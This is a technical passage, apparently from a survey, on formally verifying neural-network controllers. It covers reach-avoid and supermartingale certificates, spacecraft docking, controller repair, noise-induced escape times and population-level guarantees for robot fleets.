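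- V(x) ≤ β at every starting state;
- V(x) ≥ α at every bad state;
- V falls by at least ε in one step from every state outside the goal where V(x) ≤ β.

V starts at or below β and only decreases, so it never reaches α, and the system avoids every bad state. If V also has a lower bound γ, it can't decrease by ε forever, so the system must enter the goal within about (β − γ)/ε steps.

For the two-neuron loop in steps of 0.1, let the goal be |x| < 0.1, the bad states |x| ≥ 0.95 and the starting states |x| ≤ 0.9. V = |x| works with β = 0.9, α = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, because |x| falls by at least 0.01 from every state between 0.1 and 0.9. This guarantees that the loop reaches the goal within 80 steps. The slowest start, at 0.9, takes 33 steps.

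The conditions do not constrain the system after it enters the goal. This is acceptable if the task ends there, as in docking. Otherwise, the specification also needs an invariant set inside the goal.

Large regions are hard to certify with one function, but several certificates can be joined in sequence. The designer first trains a controller and a certificate V₀ for starting states near the goal. The set where V₀ ≤ β₀ then becomes the goal of a second controller, which starts from further away, and so on outwards. The resulting policy is a set of networks and a rule that selects the controller for the innermost region containing the state. Each stage ends after a finite number of steps, so the whole sequence does too.

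### Docking a spacecraft

Mandal and colleagues tested these certificates in a two-dimensional simulation of a 12-kilogram spacecraft docking with another. The spacecraft has thrusters of up to 1 newton along each axis, and its speed limit is 0.2 metres per second plus a small allowance that grows with distance from the target. The goal is to reach a square 0.7 metres wide around the target.

Before any verification, controllers of seven sizes were simulated in 4,000 runs each. The smallest, with two layers of four neurons, kept to the speed limit every time but docked in only 10 per cent of runs. One with two layers of 32 neurons always docked but broke the speed limit in 95 per cent of runs.

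They then trained controllers together with certificates, using counterexamples from a verifier and limiting each attempt to 12 hours. The basic method succeeded in one of 25 attempts, for the smallest starting region. Fixing the value of V in advance on the goal and on the bad states made training easier and extended the certified region to 3 metres from the target along each axis. A sequence of five certificates reached 11 metres in just over nine hours.

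The original version of this benchmark starts the spacecraft up to 150 metres away, so the certified region is still small. The proof's bound on docking time is also very loose. With ε = 10⁻⁷ and β = 1, it guarantees docking within 10 million steps if V never goes below 0 outside the goal, while most of the controllers took 50 to 60 steps in simulation.

*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, describes several other attempts on this problem. One used k-induction, which proves that some change must happen within k steps from any state. The group proved that within 12 steps from any state in the tested range, either the spacecraft's distance or its speed falls. They could not prove that it always gets closer, because it sometimes moves away first. To make the proof possible, they shrank the network's hidden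 layers from 256 neurons to 20 and changed the reward to favour direct routes.

They present this as a proof of liveness, but acknowledge in their discussion that the property is not enough. The proof shows only that the spacecraft eventually starts to move towards the target. They left for later work a proof that it then keeps getting closer.

Three reachability methods failed:

- Working forwards from the starting states, they could not find a sequence of sets that ended inside the docking region.
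- Working backwards from the docking region, they could not compute large enough sets of earlier states.
- Dividing the state space into cells and drawing an arrow wherever one cell could lead to another, they found loops, and every cell had a path out of the region.

Many of those paths don't correspond to any real trajectory. A cell records only roughly where the spacecraft is, so a path can enter a cell at one corner and leave from the opposite one. In one example, the spacecraft is approaching the target until a step between neighbouring cells reverses part of its velocity. Such false paths are especially damaging for liveness, because a single false loop prevents a proof that the spacecraft will arrive, whereas a safety proof fails only if a false path leads to a bad state.

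### Tasks with several stages, and networks with memory

Suppose a robot has to collect a parcel at A, deliver it to B and never enter a stairwell. A reach-avoid certificate with B as its only goal would also hold for a robot that gets there without the parcel. The usual solution is to write the task as a temporal-logic formula and translate it into an automaton, a small machine that records progress. Here the automaton has four states: "no parcel yet", "carrying", "delivered" and "failed". Pairing it with the robot gives a larger system whose state is the robot's position and its stage in the task. The task is then an ordinary reach-avoid problem of reaching "delivered" without entering "failed". Requirements that repeat forever, such as □◇(at a customer's door), need the stronger condition that the automaton passes through a chosen state infinitely often.

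The policy also needs the current stage of the task as an input. In the same corridor, it should turn towards A before collecting the parcel and towards B afterwards, and a network that receives only the position cannot do both. The main drawback is the size of the automaton. Tracking visits to ten places in any order takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states, and the verifier has to check each of them together with every region of the robot's state space. Marzari and colleagues regard this growth as a reason formal verification is intractable for long tasks in high dimensions.

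Recurrent networks keep track of the past themselves by carrying a list of numbers, the hidden state, from one step to the next. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) verify temporal-logic requirements for such networks by treating the hidden state as part of the system's state. They prove that an algorithm can always decide requirements with a fixed time limit if the system is piecewise linear, and that no algorithm can decide every requirement that has no time limit.

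Three partial methods can be combined to check requirements that have no time limit. The first checks a limited number of steps. The second looks for a lasso, a trajectory that returns to an earlier state without reaching the goal and can therefore repeat forever. The third looks for an invariant set.

Over-approximation can also build up through a network's memory. In a small example from Hosseini and colleagues, a recurrent network's output is always 0, but propagated bounds put it between 0 and 1 after one step, 0 and 2 after two, and 0 and 3 after three. Encoding the network exactly as a mixed-integer program gives the correct answer. They compute the quick bounds first, partly to simplify the exact problem.

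Researchers proved that a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons keeps the pole of a simulated cart-pole balanced forever. The proof took less than 12 seconds for each of four angle limits. A policy with a single layer of 16 neurons failed all four, and two of the checks on one with 32 neurons timed out at 10,000 seconds. The proofs apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart-pole. Checking more steps ahead also took much longer. For a simulated lunar lander, checking the angle after two steps took a tenth of a second, and checking it after ten took between 6 and 10 minutes. An earlier exact method took 23 to 37 minutes for the ten-step check.

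### Repairing a policy after a failed proof

A failed proof often shows where the policy goes wrong. Blocking only the last action before the bad state can be too late. For example, if a car is 20 metres behind another and needs more than that to stop, no action can prevent a collision. The repair has to change the policy's actions earlier, while the gap is still longer than the braking distance. Retraining may achieve this, but it can also change behaviour that was fine before.

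Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use the failed reachability analysis to decide which actions to change. Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and apply one fixed action in each:

1. It propagates boxes forwards until one of them might lead to a bad state.
2. It looks for a different action from that box with a safe continuation. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for a continuation one step longer.
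3. It collects the requirements from all such failures. Two of them may demand different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for one action per cell that satisfies them all while staying close to the original policy.
4. It resumes the forward analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect.

The search ends when the boxes stop spreading, which proves safety for all time, or when it reaches a set number of steps. It can also return "unknown". ReachECO stores states from which it has shown that no available action avoids disaster. On a cruise-control task, storing these states cut the average time for verification and repair from 163 seconds to 29.

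All five cruise-control policies ended up with proofs covering unlimited time, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. In a comparison where every method was given the lost states in advance, ReachECO changed about 8 per cent of the controller's behaviour by the developers' measure. Two retraining methods also produced proofs, but changed 97 and 48 per cent of the behaviour.

In another test, a simulated car showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 runs, yet the analysis found a possible violation after three steps. Changing the policy's action in 39 cells was enough to obtain a proof of safety, which the original policy lacked. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the change removed a rare danger or only a false alarm caused by loose bounds.

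They also certified that three controllers for a version of the docking task stay safe until docking. Reachability analysis worked there partly because each cell has a single known action, so there is no need to bound a network's output over a range of states. In the controller with the most unsafe behaviour, ReachECO changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. So far the method has handled only systems with few state variables, and the search takes a lot of computation when a mistake leads to disaster only many steps later.

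### When an obstacle blocks the way

Stability and safety can conflict. For example, consider a robot on a flat floor whose goal is the origin and whose controller sets its velocity directly, so that dx/dt = u. Without obstacles, u = −x makes the goal globally asymptotically stable, with V = ‖x‖² as the Lyapunov function. Suppose we then add a wall along x₁ = 3, from x₂ = −2 to x₂ = 2, and a safety filter that removes any velocity component pointing into the wall.

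A robot that starts at (5, 1) heads straight for the goal and meets the wall at (3, 0.6). It then slides along the wall to (3, 0), the wall's closest point to the goal, and gets stuck. The same happens from every start whose straight path to the goal crosses the wall. The filter keeps the robot safe but creates a new equilibrium that attracts a whole region. To get round the wall from there, the robot would have to go to one of its ends, where V is 13 instead of 9, and a controller that has to reduce V at every moment cannot do that.

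Replacing V with the length of the shortest path round the wall solves most of the problem. From (3, 0), that path is about 5.6 metres long, and the remaining length decreases all the way to the goal. But the left and right routes are equally long from that point, so the controller's action has to change abruptly there. Rotating bodies have the same obstruction, except that it involves a circle of angles instead of a ring of starting points around the obstacle. The same remedy works here. The controller can store its choice of left or right and change it only when the other route is clearly shorter.

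One reply to the conflict is to write both requirements into a single specification with an explicit order of priority. For this robot, it could say:

1. The robot never touches the wall.
2. From a named set of starting positions, it reaches the goal within a stated time.
3. If it cannot reach the goal, it stops at a named waiting place and signals for help.

A controller can apply such an order at every moment by picking the action closest to the preferred one that satisfies dB/dt ≤ −αB for safety and dV/dt ≤ −cV + s for convergence. Here c is the required rate and s ≥ 0 is a slack term that the controller keeps as small as it can. The safety condition has no slack, so when the two conditions conflict, the controller relaxes the one for convergence. For the robot stuck at (3, 0), s is 9c, and an operator who monitors s can see that progress has stopped.

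Giving safety priority over the task determines which requirement is relaxed when the two conflict, but the robot can still get stuck behind a wall. A reach-avoid proof is more demanding because it must show that the policy reaches the goal safely from every start in a given set. No certificate can exist if the set includes starts from which the policy gets stuck.

Putting safety first also assumes that stopping is safe. A car that stops on a motorway, or a drone that hovers behind a wall until its battery runs out, follows this rule but can still cause an accident. The drone's specification should therefore include battery level in the state and count being airborne with no charge as a bad state. The drone then has to turn back while it still has enough charge to land.

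## Guarantees when the system is random

The proofs so far assume that the starting state determines the whole trajectory. Gusts, sensor noise and uneven ground break that assumption, so the same controller can succeed on one run and fail on the next from the same start. Most guarantees become statements about probability, and some no longer hold.

### Why certainty is lost

Add white noise of strength σ to the running example:

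dx = (x + u) dt + σ dW.

Here W is Brownian motion. Over a time t, the noise alone would move the state by a random amount with standard deviation σ√t. At σ = 0.3 the controller usually keeps x within a few tenths of 0, well inside the region of attraction |x| < 1. But white noise has no upper limit, so from any state in the region, the chance of leaving within the next unit of time is at least some fixed q > 0. The chance of staying for n units is then at most (1 − q)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so every trajectory eventually leaves with probability 1.

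To estimate how long this takes, picture the state as a ball in a valley whose slope at each point equals the controller's push back towards 0. The height of the rim follows from adding up the slope:

1. Between 0 and 1/2 the loop is dx/dt = −x, so the slope is x and the ground rises by 1/8.
2. Between 1/2 and 1 the loop is dx/dt = x − 1, so the slope is 1 − x and the ground rises by another 1/8.
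3. At x = 1 the ground is level again, at a height of 1/4, and beyond that it falls away.

Hendrik Kramers derived an approximation for the mean time to escape over such a barrier. For a barrier of height 1/4, with a curvature of 1 at the bottom and at the top and two rims to escape over, the mean time is π·exp(1/(2σ²)). This is about 810 units of time at σ = 0.3, about 840,000 at σ = 0.2 and about 10²² at σ = 0.1. These are the times until the state escapes permanently. It first reaches ±1 in about half the time, because a state on the rim is as likely to fall back as to escape.

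The formula is accurate for small σ, when the barrier is high compared with the noise. At σ = 0.3 it gives a mean time to first touch of 406, close to the value of about 410 from numerically integrating the exact expression. At σ = 0.7 the exponent is only about 1, and the formula is no longer reliable.

Controllers with the same region of attraction can have very different mean escape times. If the controller pushes back with −4x instead of −2x, up to the same limit of 1, the region is still |x| < 1, but the barrier rises from 1/4 to 3/8 and the mean escape time at σ = 0.3 rises from about 810 to about 7,500.

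### Four different guarantees

The table separates four properties that people may call "safe" or "stable" in a random system. In the example, the unsafe states are |x| ≥ 1, the goal is |x| ≤ 0.1 and σ is 0.3.

| Property | Definition | Running example with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Almost-sure stability of a set | The distance from the set tends to 0 with probability 1 | False for every bounded set |
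| Safety over a finite horizon T | The state avoids the unsafe set up to time T with probability at least p | From 0 with T = 10, true for p up to about 0.98 |
| Safety over an infinite horizon | The state avoids the unsafe set forever with probability at least p | False for every p above 0 |
| Probabilistic reach-avoid | The state reaches the goal before any unsafe state with probability at least p | From 0.5, true for p up to about 0.975; from 0.9, up to about 0.36 |

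Starting from 0.9, the loop converges without noise but fails nearly two-thirds of the time with it. No other policy could restore the infinite-horizon guarantee, because the motor has limited strength and the noise can always exceed it. A guarantee that holds with certainty may still be possible if the noise has a known maximum.

### Turning an average into a probability

Proofs about random systems use a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. A gambler's money in an unfavourable game behaves this way: it may rise for a while, but not on average. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-Based Verification of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Policies*, use a version of the earlier reach-avoid certificate in which V has to fall only on average. It consists of a continuous function V and a number λ > 1 such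 that

- V is never negative;
- V ≤ 1 at every starting state;
- V ≥ λ at every unsafe state;
- from every state outside the goal where V ≤ λ, the expected value of V after one step is lower by at least some fixed ε > 0.

The system then reaches the goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ.

This can be tried by hand on the running example in steps of 0.1, with a fair coin that adds or subtracts 0.1 at each step. The next state is 0.9x ± 0.1 for |x| ≤ 1/2, and 1.1x − 0.1 ± 0.1 for x above 1/2. Let the starting states be |x| ≤ 0.3, the goal |x| ≤ 0.25 and the unsafe states |x| ≥ 0.9, and take V = x²/0.09. V is then at most 1 at the start and at least 9 in the unsafe set. On average it falls by about 0.02 per step at the edge of the goal, by 0.42 at x = 1/2 and by 0.09 at x = 0.9, so ε = 0.02 works. The probability bound follows in four steps:

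1. Follow a trajectory until it enters the goal or V reaches 9, and freeze V there. The frozen V never rises on average, so its expected value at any later time is at most 1.
2. Let q be the probability that V has reached 9 by that time. V is at least 9 in those cases and never negative in the others, so its expected value is at least 9q. This is Markov's inequality.
3. Therefore q ≤ 1/9. The bound is the same at every time, so it also limits the chance that V ever reaches 9. Ville's inequality is the general form: a non-negative supermartingale that starts at V₀ ever reaches λ with probability at most V₀/λ.
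4. Until the trajectory stops, the expected value of V falls by at least 0.02 per step and can't go below zero. The expected number of steps is therefore at most 50, and the trajectory stops with probability 1.

So the loop reaches its goal safely with probability at least 8/9, or about 89 per cent.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) sorts certificates by the theorems they rely on. Safety certificates rely on an inequality like Ville's, reachability certificates on a convergence theorem, and reach-avoid certificates on both, as in the steps above.

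A bound of this kind can be very loose. With white noise of σ = 0.3 and the same sets, V = x²/0.09 again limits the probability of failure to 11 per cent, but the exact probability starting from x = 0.3 is about 0.26 per cent. The bound is loose because V grows only ninefold between 0.3 and 0.9, while the true probability of failure grows almost four hundredfold. A function with the right shape would bring the bound arbitrarily close to 0.26 per cent, which is a good reason to train V as a network instead of fixing a formula in advance.

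The bound also improves if it accounts for how long the system takes to reach an unsafe state. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) proves that if V shrinks on average by a factor of γ at each step, and the system needs at least N steps to reach an unsafe state, the probability of failure is at most γ^N/λ. In the coin example, γ is about 0.990 and N is 10, so the bound falls only from 11.1 to 10.1 per cent. The gain is much larger when λ is large. In the paper's own test system, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 100, the guaranteed probability of safety rises from 99 to 99.87 per cent.

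### Checking infinitely many states with a finite grid

The expected-decrease condition has to hold at every state, but a verifier can evaluate it only at finitely many grid points. Lipschitz constants make it possible to extend the result to the states in between. A function with Lipschitz constant L changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. If the expected decrease has Lipschitz constant K and exceeds τK at a grid point, the condition also holds at every state within τ of that point.

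*Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) uses K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1), where L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the plant and the policy. For the coin example these are about 22.2, 1.1 and 2, which makes K about 96. The smallest decrease is 0.02, so each point covers only about 0.0002 on either side, and the states between 0.25 and 0.9 need about 1,500 points. The decrease changes at a rate of at most 2.1, and using that rate as K would reduce the number of points to 33. The difference matters far more with several state variables, because each one multiplies the number of points.

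The verifier must also bound the expected value of V, because a network's average over random noise has no simple formula. It splits the range of the noise into cells, bounds V from above on each, and adds up the bounds weighted by the probability of each cell. This adds computation at every point of the first grid.

Badings and colleagues reduced the number of points in two ways. First, they computed smaller Lipschitz constants by weighting the neurons in each layer differently when measuring distance. Second, they refined the grid only where refinement could help. If V violates a condition at a grid point, a finer grid won't fix it, so the verifier returns the point to training as a counterexample. If only the stricter condition with the safety margin τK fails, the verifier splits that cell and checks the pieces. In the coin example, the cells near x = 1/2 could be twenty times as wide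 as those near the goal, because V falls twenty times as fast near x = 1/2.

### What researchers have certified

In the experiments by Badings and colleagues, counterexample-guided training of V and the policy usually took 10 to 30 rounds of about 20 seconds each. For a two-dimensional linear system, they certified reach-avoid probabilities of up to 99.995 per cent within a limit of one hour. They counted a probability as certified if at least four of five training runs succeeded. They certified up to 90 per cent for a harder version of the same system and up to 95 per cent for a system with three state variables, the largest they tested. Training may have changed the policy the user supplied, so the certified policy is not necessarily the same one.

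Longer tasks can be split into stages. Žikelić and colleagues tested this on a robot moving through nine rooms, modelled with two state variables and random noise in each step. Training one policy for the whole route gave no certificate. They then trained a separate policy and certificate for each passage between rooms, with a limit of four hours each, and searched for a route made of certified passages. The best route had three passages, with guarantees of 72.3, 61.5 and 74.5 per cent, and the guarantee for the whole route was 33.0 per cent.

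A guaranteed success probability of one in three would be too low to be useful for most robots. The true probability is probably much higher, since none of the plotted trajectories of the three policies touched a wall. But the lower bound for a whole route is the product of the lower bounds for its stages, so every stage needs a high one.

In continuous time, the decrease condition uses the expected rate of change of V, which includes an extra term for the noise. With one state variable, this term is half of σ² times the second derivative of V. For V = x² in the running example, the expected rate is 2x(x + u) + σ². In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) apply certified training, with its bounds over boxes, to this kind of expression. When the loss reaches zero, the certificate is valid and needs no separate verifier. They report that this works for up to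 five state variables, whereas a 2025 continuous-time method had examples with only two.

For systems with more than five variables, Kong and colleagues replaced the boxes with random samples of the state. This method scaled to at least ten variables, but it only shows, with high confidence, that the conditions hold on all but a small share of the states, where they may fail. Ville's inequality needs the conditions to hold at every state a trajectory might visit, so even a small set of exceptions could matter if many trajectories pass through it.

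Other papers from 2026 extend supermartingale certificates to more properties and uses. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* concerns a class of specifications that contains all of linear temporal logic. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* connects certificates with the estimates of future reward that many reinforcement learning methods already compute. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* deals with checking certificates while a system runs.

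### A gap in a proof of almost-sure stability

Ansaripour and colleagues aim to prove a stronger property than a reach-avoid probability. They want the loop to eventually enter a chosen set and stay there with probability 1, even if noise can push it out at first. Their certificate requires V to decrease in expectation wherever V ≥ M. Outside the chosen set, V must exceed M by at least the most it can change in one step plus a margin δ. The loop then reaches the inner set V ≤ M with probability 1. Each time it leaves the inner set, the probability that it also leaves the chosen set before returning is at most some p < 1, by Ville's inequality. They conclude that the loop leaves the chosen set N times with probability at most p^N, and therefore leaves only finitely often with probability 1.

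The last step does not follow. A counterexample is the loop x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) ± 0.1 on the states from −1 to 1, where a fair coin picks the sign (plus for heads) and the chosen set is |x| < 0.8. V = |x| meets every condition, with M = 0.2, ε = 0.02, a largest step of 0.2 and δ = 0.4. But thirty heads in a row take the state above 0.9 from any start, and with probability 1 this happens infinitely often, so the state keeps leaving the chosen set. The bound p, here 1/2, applies to each excursion from the inner set separately, and the loop makes infinitely many excursions.

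The certificate proves that the loop keeps returning to the inner set with probability 1, which is useful but weaker than proving that it eventually stays there. This weaker guarantee applies to the two experiments from 2022, on a linear system and a pendulum with two state variables each. Training and verification took 3,660 and 2,619 seconds, respectively. The chosen sets covered about 97 and 98 per cent of the state space, each leaving out two small corners. The loops could keep visiting those corners if the noise can still carry them there.

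*Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) cites another challenge to almost-sure claims, a 2023 paper by So, Clark and Fan. According to that paper's title, the almost-sure safety guarantees of one kind of stochastic barrier function do not hold.

### Probabilistic regions of attraction

A random system can converge to a point if the noise fades to zero there. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Su, De Sterck and Liu, 2025) assumes this and defines the p-region of attraction as the set of starting states from which the system converges with probability at least p. The assumption suits noise that scales with the state, such as random variation in a motor's gain, but under persistent gusts the running example has an empty p-region for every p above 0.

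If V is zero only at the equilibrium and its expected rate of change is negative at every other state with V < c, the system converges from x₀ with probability at least 1 − V(x₀)/c. Su and colleagues applied this to a Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable test system, with noise half the size of each state variable. Their quadratic certificate has c = 2.32 and gives V = 2.24x₁² when x₂ = 0. It guarantees convergence with probability at least 76 per cent from (0.5, 0), but only 3 per cent from (1, 0).

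A neural network trained on a stochastic version of Zubov's equation extended the certified region. The network's function W did not meet the conditions near the equilibrium, so it was combined with the quadratic certificate. W guarantees a probability of entering a small set around the equilibrium from outside, the quadratic certificate guarantees a probability of reaching the equilibrium from there, and the product of the two is the overall guarantee. An SMT solver checked both certificates.

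Noise can also help a system converge. Su and colleagues simulated 10,000 noisy trajectories from a point outside the noise-free system's region of attraction, and more than 10 per cent converged. A probabilistic region of attraction can therefore include points that the deterministic one excludes.

### What simulated runs can show

An alternative to a certificate is to run the loop many times and count the failures. If the probability of failure is q, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − q)^n, which is below 5 per cent once q exceeds about 3/n. So 3,000 runs without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that q is below 0.1 per cent.

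Simulation is often more accurate when failures are fairly common. For the running example at σ = 0.3, the certificate above bounded the failure rate at 11 per cent. In comparison, 10,000 simulated runs from x = 0.3 would produce about 26 failures, which would put the rate below about 0.4 per cent. The number of runs needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of state variables, and the simulator can include parts that no verifier could handle.

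Simulation needs many more runs when failures are rare. At σ = 0.2, the chance that the loop touches ±1 within 10 units of time, starting from 0, is about 2 in 100,000. Estimating this probability with a standard error of a tenth of its value requires about 100 failures, and hence about 5 million runs. That is quick for a loop with one state variable, but a detailed simulator that needs a minute per run would take more than nine years on a single machine. Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs by making harmful noise more frequent and correcting for this in the count, but the designer has to guess correctly which noise is harmful.

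A test with random starts estimates the average failure rate over those starts, whereas a certificate bounds the rate from every start in the set. Žikelić and colleagues also point out that statistical methods usually do not apply to requirements without a time limit. Both methods depend on the assumed noise, so their results may not hold if conditions change.

### Choosing the probability

A probability means little without a time horizon. If one unit of time in the running example is a second, the loop at σ = 0.2 runs for almost ten days on average before it escapes. That may be acceptable for one machine that an operator can reset, but in a fleet of a thousand, one machine escapes every 14 minutes on average.

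The same arithmetic applies to failure rates per hour. Suppose a delivery robot fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and a company runs 10,000 of them for eight hours a day. The company should expect 0.8 failures a day, or about 290 a year. A single robot used eight hours a day for ten years has about a 25 per cent chance of at least one such failure. The expected number of failures is the same even if the robots don't fail independently, but a shared cause, such as a storm over a city, can cause many of them on the same day.

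If the company will accept one expected failure in ten years across the whole fleet, the rate per robot has to be below about 3.4 failures per billion hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 900 million hours without a failure, three times as many as the fleet will run in those ten years.

Certificates have not reached such targets for systems of realistic size either. The 99.995 per cent that Badings and colleagues certified applies to one attempt at a task, in a system with two state variables. If each of 10,000 robots made twenty attempts a day, that guarantee would still allow ten failures a day. Improving the machine itself may bring the quickest gains. In the running example, making the motor 1.5 times as strong lengthens the average escape time about a thousandfold, the same effect as cutting the noise from 0.3 to 0.2.

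## Requirements on a population rather than on one trajectory

Multiplying one robot's failure rate by the size of a fleet gives the expected number of failures, but some limits apply to the fleet as a whole. Suppose that delivery robots alternate between a depot and a bridge, spending one step in each, and that at most 60 per cent of the fleet may be on the bridge at once. The share on the bridge depends on where the robots start:

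| Step | Share on the bridge, fleet starting half and half | Share on the bridge, fleet starting in the depot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% |

The fleet that starts with half its robots on the bridge and half in the depot always complies, while the one that starts entirely in the depot breaks the rule every second step. Yet each robot in either fleet alternates between the two places, so nobody can tell the fleets apart by checking trajectories one at a time. The share on the bridge is easy to check, because if it is p now, it will be 1 − p at the next step. The fleet therefore complies forever exactly when p starts between 40 and 60 per cent.

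### From one distribution to the next

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. A distribution μ gives the share of the population in each state. If robots in state s take action a with probability π(a | s, μ), the next distribution is

μ(k+1)(s′) = Σ μ(k)(s) π(a | s, μ(k)) P(s′ | s, a), summed over all s and a.

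Individual robots may move at random, but the starting distribution and the policy determine the whole sequence of distributions over time. A distributional property is a requirement on that sequence.

The formula allows the policy to depend on μ, which is enough to make the fleet that starts in the depot comply. For example, if p is the current share of robots on the bridge, each robot in the depot could leave with probability 0.6/(1 − p), or with certainty if that number exceeds 1, while robots on the bridge always return. The share on the bridge is then 0, 60, 40, 60, 40 per cent and so on, which meets the requirement. However, every robot in the depot has to know the current share on the bridge.

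### How this differs from guarantees on single runs

The probability bounds in the previous section apply to single runs, so they can give a different answer from a requirement on the population. Every robot in the example reaches the bridge with probability 1, but the half-and-half fleet never has 90 per cent of its robots there at the same time. When the goal is to avoid a region, a bound on single runs is stricter. If each robot has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever entering, the expected share of the fleet inside never exceeds 10 per cent. But a fleet can also stay within that limit while every robot enters the region, if a tenth of them pass through at a time.

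Distributional reinforcement learning has a similar name but concerns how a policy's total reward, or return, varies between runs. If each robot earns a point for every step on the bridge, all robots in both fleets earn the same return over any even number of steps, so we cannot tell from the returns which fleet overloads the bridge. Distribution shift, also a separate concept, is a change in conditions between training and use.

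### A certificate for distributions

Akshay, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Policy Verification and Synthesis for MDPs under Distributional Reach-avoidance Properties*, present what they believe is the first automated method for proving that a population reaches a target distribution and stays safe until then. Their certificate consists of a ranking function R, which gives each distribution a number, and an invariant I, which is a set of distributions. They must satisfy five conditions:

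- the starting distribution is in I;
- from every distribution in I outside the target, the next distribution is also in I;
- every distribution in I is safe;
- R is never negative on I;
- R falls by at least 1 in each step from a distribution in I outside the target.

The population stays in I, and is therefore safe, until it reaches the target. It must get there eventually, because R cannot fall by 1 forever without becoming negative.

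To try this by hand, suppose the bridge leads to a work site where the robots stay. At each step, half of the robots in the depot move onto the bridge, and all of the robots on the bridge move to the site. Let d, b and s be the shares of robots in the depot, on the bridge and at the site. At least 90 per cent of the robots must reach the site, and no more than 60 per cent may be on the bridge at any step.

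I can be the set of all distributions with b ≤ 0.6. The next share on the bridge is d/2, which is at most 0.5, so the fleet never leaves I. R can be 30d + 10b. After one step R equals 20d, so it falls by 10(d + b), or 10(1 − s), which is more than 1 as long as s is below 0.9. If all robots start in the depot, R starts at 30, so the fleet is guaranteed to arrive within 30 steps, although it actually needs only five.

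The certificate is also complete, meaning that one exists whenever a policy that depends only on the current distribution succeeds. In this certificate, I is the list of distributions from the start to the first one in the target, and R is the number of steps remaining. No distribution can appear twice in I, because the policy would then loop forever and never reach the target. All five conditions hold, provided that the target distribution is itself safe.

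For this kind of task, it is enough to consider policies that look only at the current distribution. If any policy succeeds from a given start, there is one that succeeds in the fewest steps. It never visits the same distribution twice, since cutting out the loop would be quicker, so a policy that looks only at the current distribution can make the same moves. Akshay and colleagues point out that policies that look only at a robot's own state, even with limited memory, can fail where distribution-based policies succeed.

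### How a computer finds the certificate

The list of distributions doesn't help in practice, because writing it down requires knowing that the population reaches the target. Deciding whether it does is as hard as the Skolem problem, which asks whether a given entry in the powers of a matrix ever becomes zero. As of 2024, nobody had found an algorithm for that problem or proved that none exists. The difficulty arises even when there are no actions to choose and the target is "exactly a quarter of the population in state 1". For single runs of a finite MDP, the corresponding reach-avoid question can be decided in polynomial time.

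The method therefore searches for certificates of a simple form:

1. Write R as a weighted sum of the shares plus a constant, and I as a fixed number of linear inequalities, all with unknown coefficients. If the user has no policy yet, its action probabilities are unknowns too.
2. Write out the five conditions. Most of them have the form "for every distribution that satisfies these inequalities, this other inequality holds".
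3. Remove the words "for every" with Farkas' lemma. It states that one linear inequality follows from others (if these have a solution) exactly when it is a sum of non-negative multiples of them, plus a non-negative constant.
4. Give the resulting equations and inequalities to an SMT solver.

In the example, R must fall by at least 1 whenever 0.9 − s ≥ 0. The amount left over is 10(1 − s) − 1 = 10(0.9 − s), so the multiplier in step 3 is 10.

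If the solver finds an answer, the proof is valid. If a policy does not depend on the distribution and has a certificate of this form, the method can find that certificate once the user allows enough inequalities in I. This guarantee does not cover policies that depend on the distribution.

Akshay and colleagues tested the method mainly on robot swarms in grids. At least 90 per cent of the robots had to be in the target cells at some step, and at every earlier step at most 10 per cent could be in the restricted cells. One inequality for I was enough in every case.

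| Grid | Reachable cells | Checking a given policy | Finding a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 4 | 7 | under 2 s | under 3 s |
| 3 × 5 | 11 | under 4 s | under 8 s |
| 5 × 4 | 15 | under 3 s | 7 s |
| 8 × 8 | 32 | 9 s | no answer in 10 minutes |
| 20 × 10 | 88 | 70 s | no answer in 10 minutes |

The method also verified two small models without actions, one of insulin in the body and one of web page ranking. Its running times do not depend on the number of robots, because it tracks only their distribution, which takes 88 numbers on the largest grid. A model that followed 100 robots separately on that grid would have 88¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10¹⁹⁴. The solver's running time could still vary by a factor of 10 to 100 on the same problem.

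### Requirements that repeat

A delivery fleet may need to return to the same distribution repeatedly, which a reach-avoid certificate cannot express. *Omega-regular Verification and Control for Distributional Specifications in MDPs* (Akshay, Neysari and Žikelić, 2025) extends the method to omega-regular specifications, which include all of linear temporal logic. It pairs the current distribution with the kind of automaton described earlier, and the specification holds if the automaton can visit certain states, called accepting states, infinitely often.

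As before, the ranking function must stay non-negative, but it only has to fall by at least 1 per step while the automaton is in a non-accepting state. At an accepting state it may increase. Because the function cannot fall below zero, the automaton must reach an accepting state again after finitely many steps.

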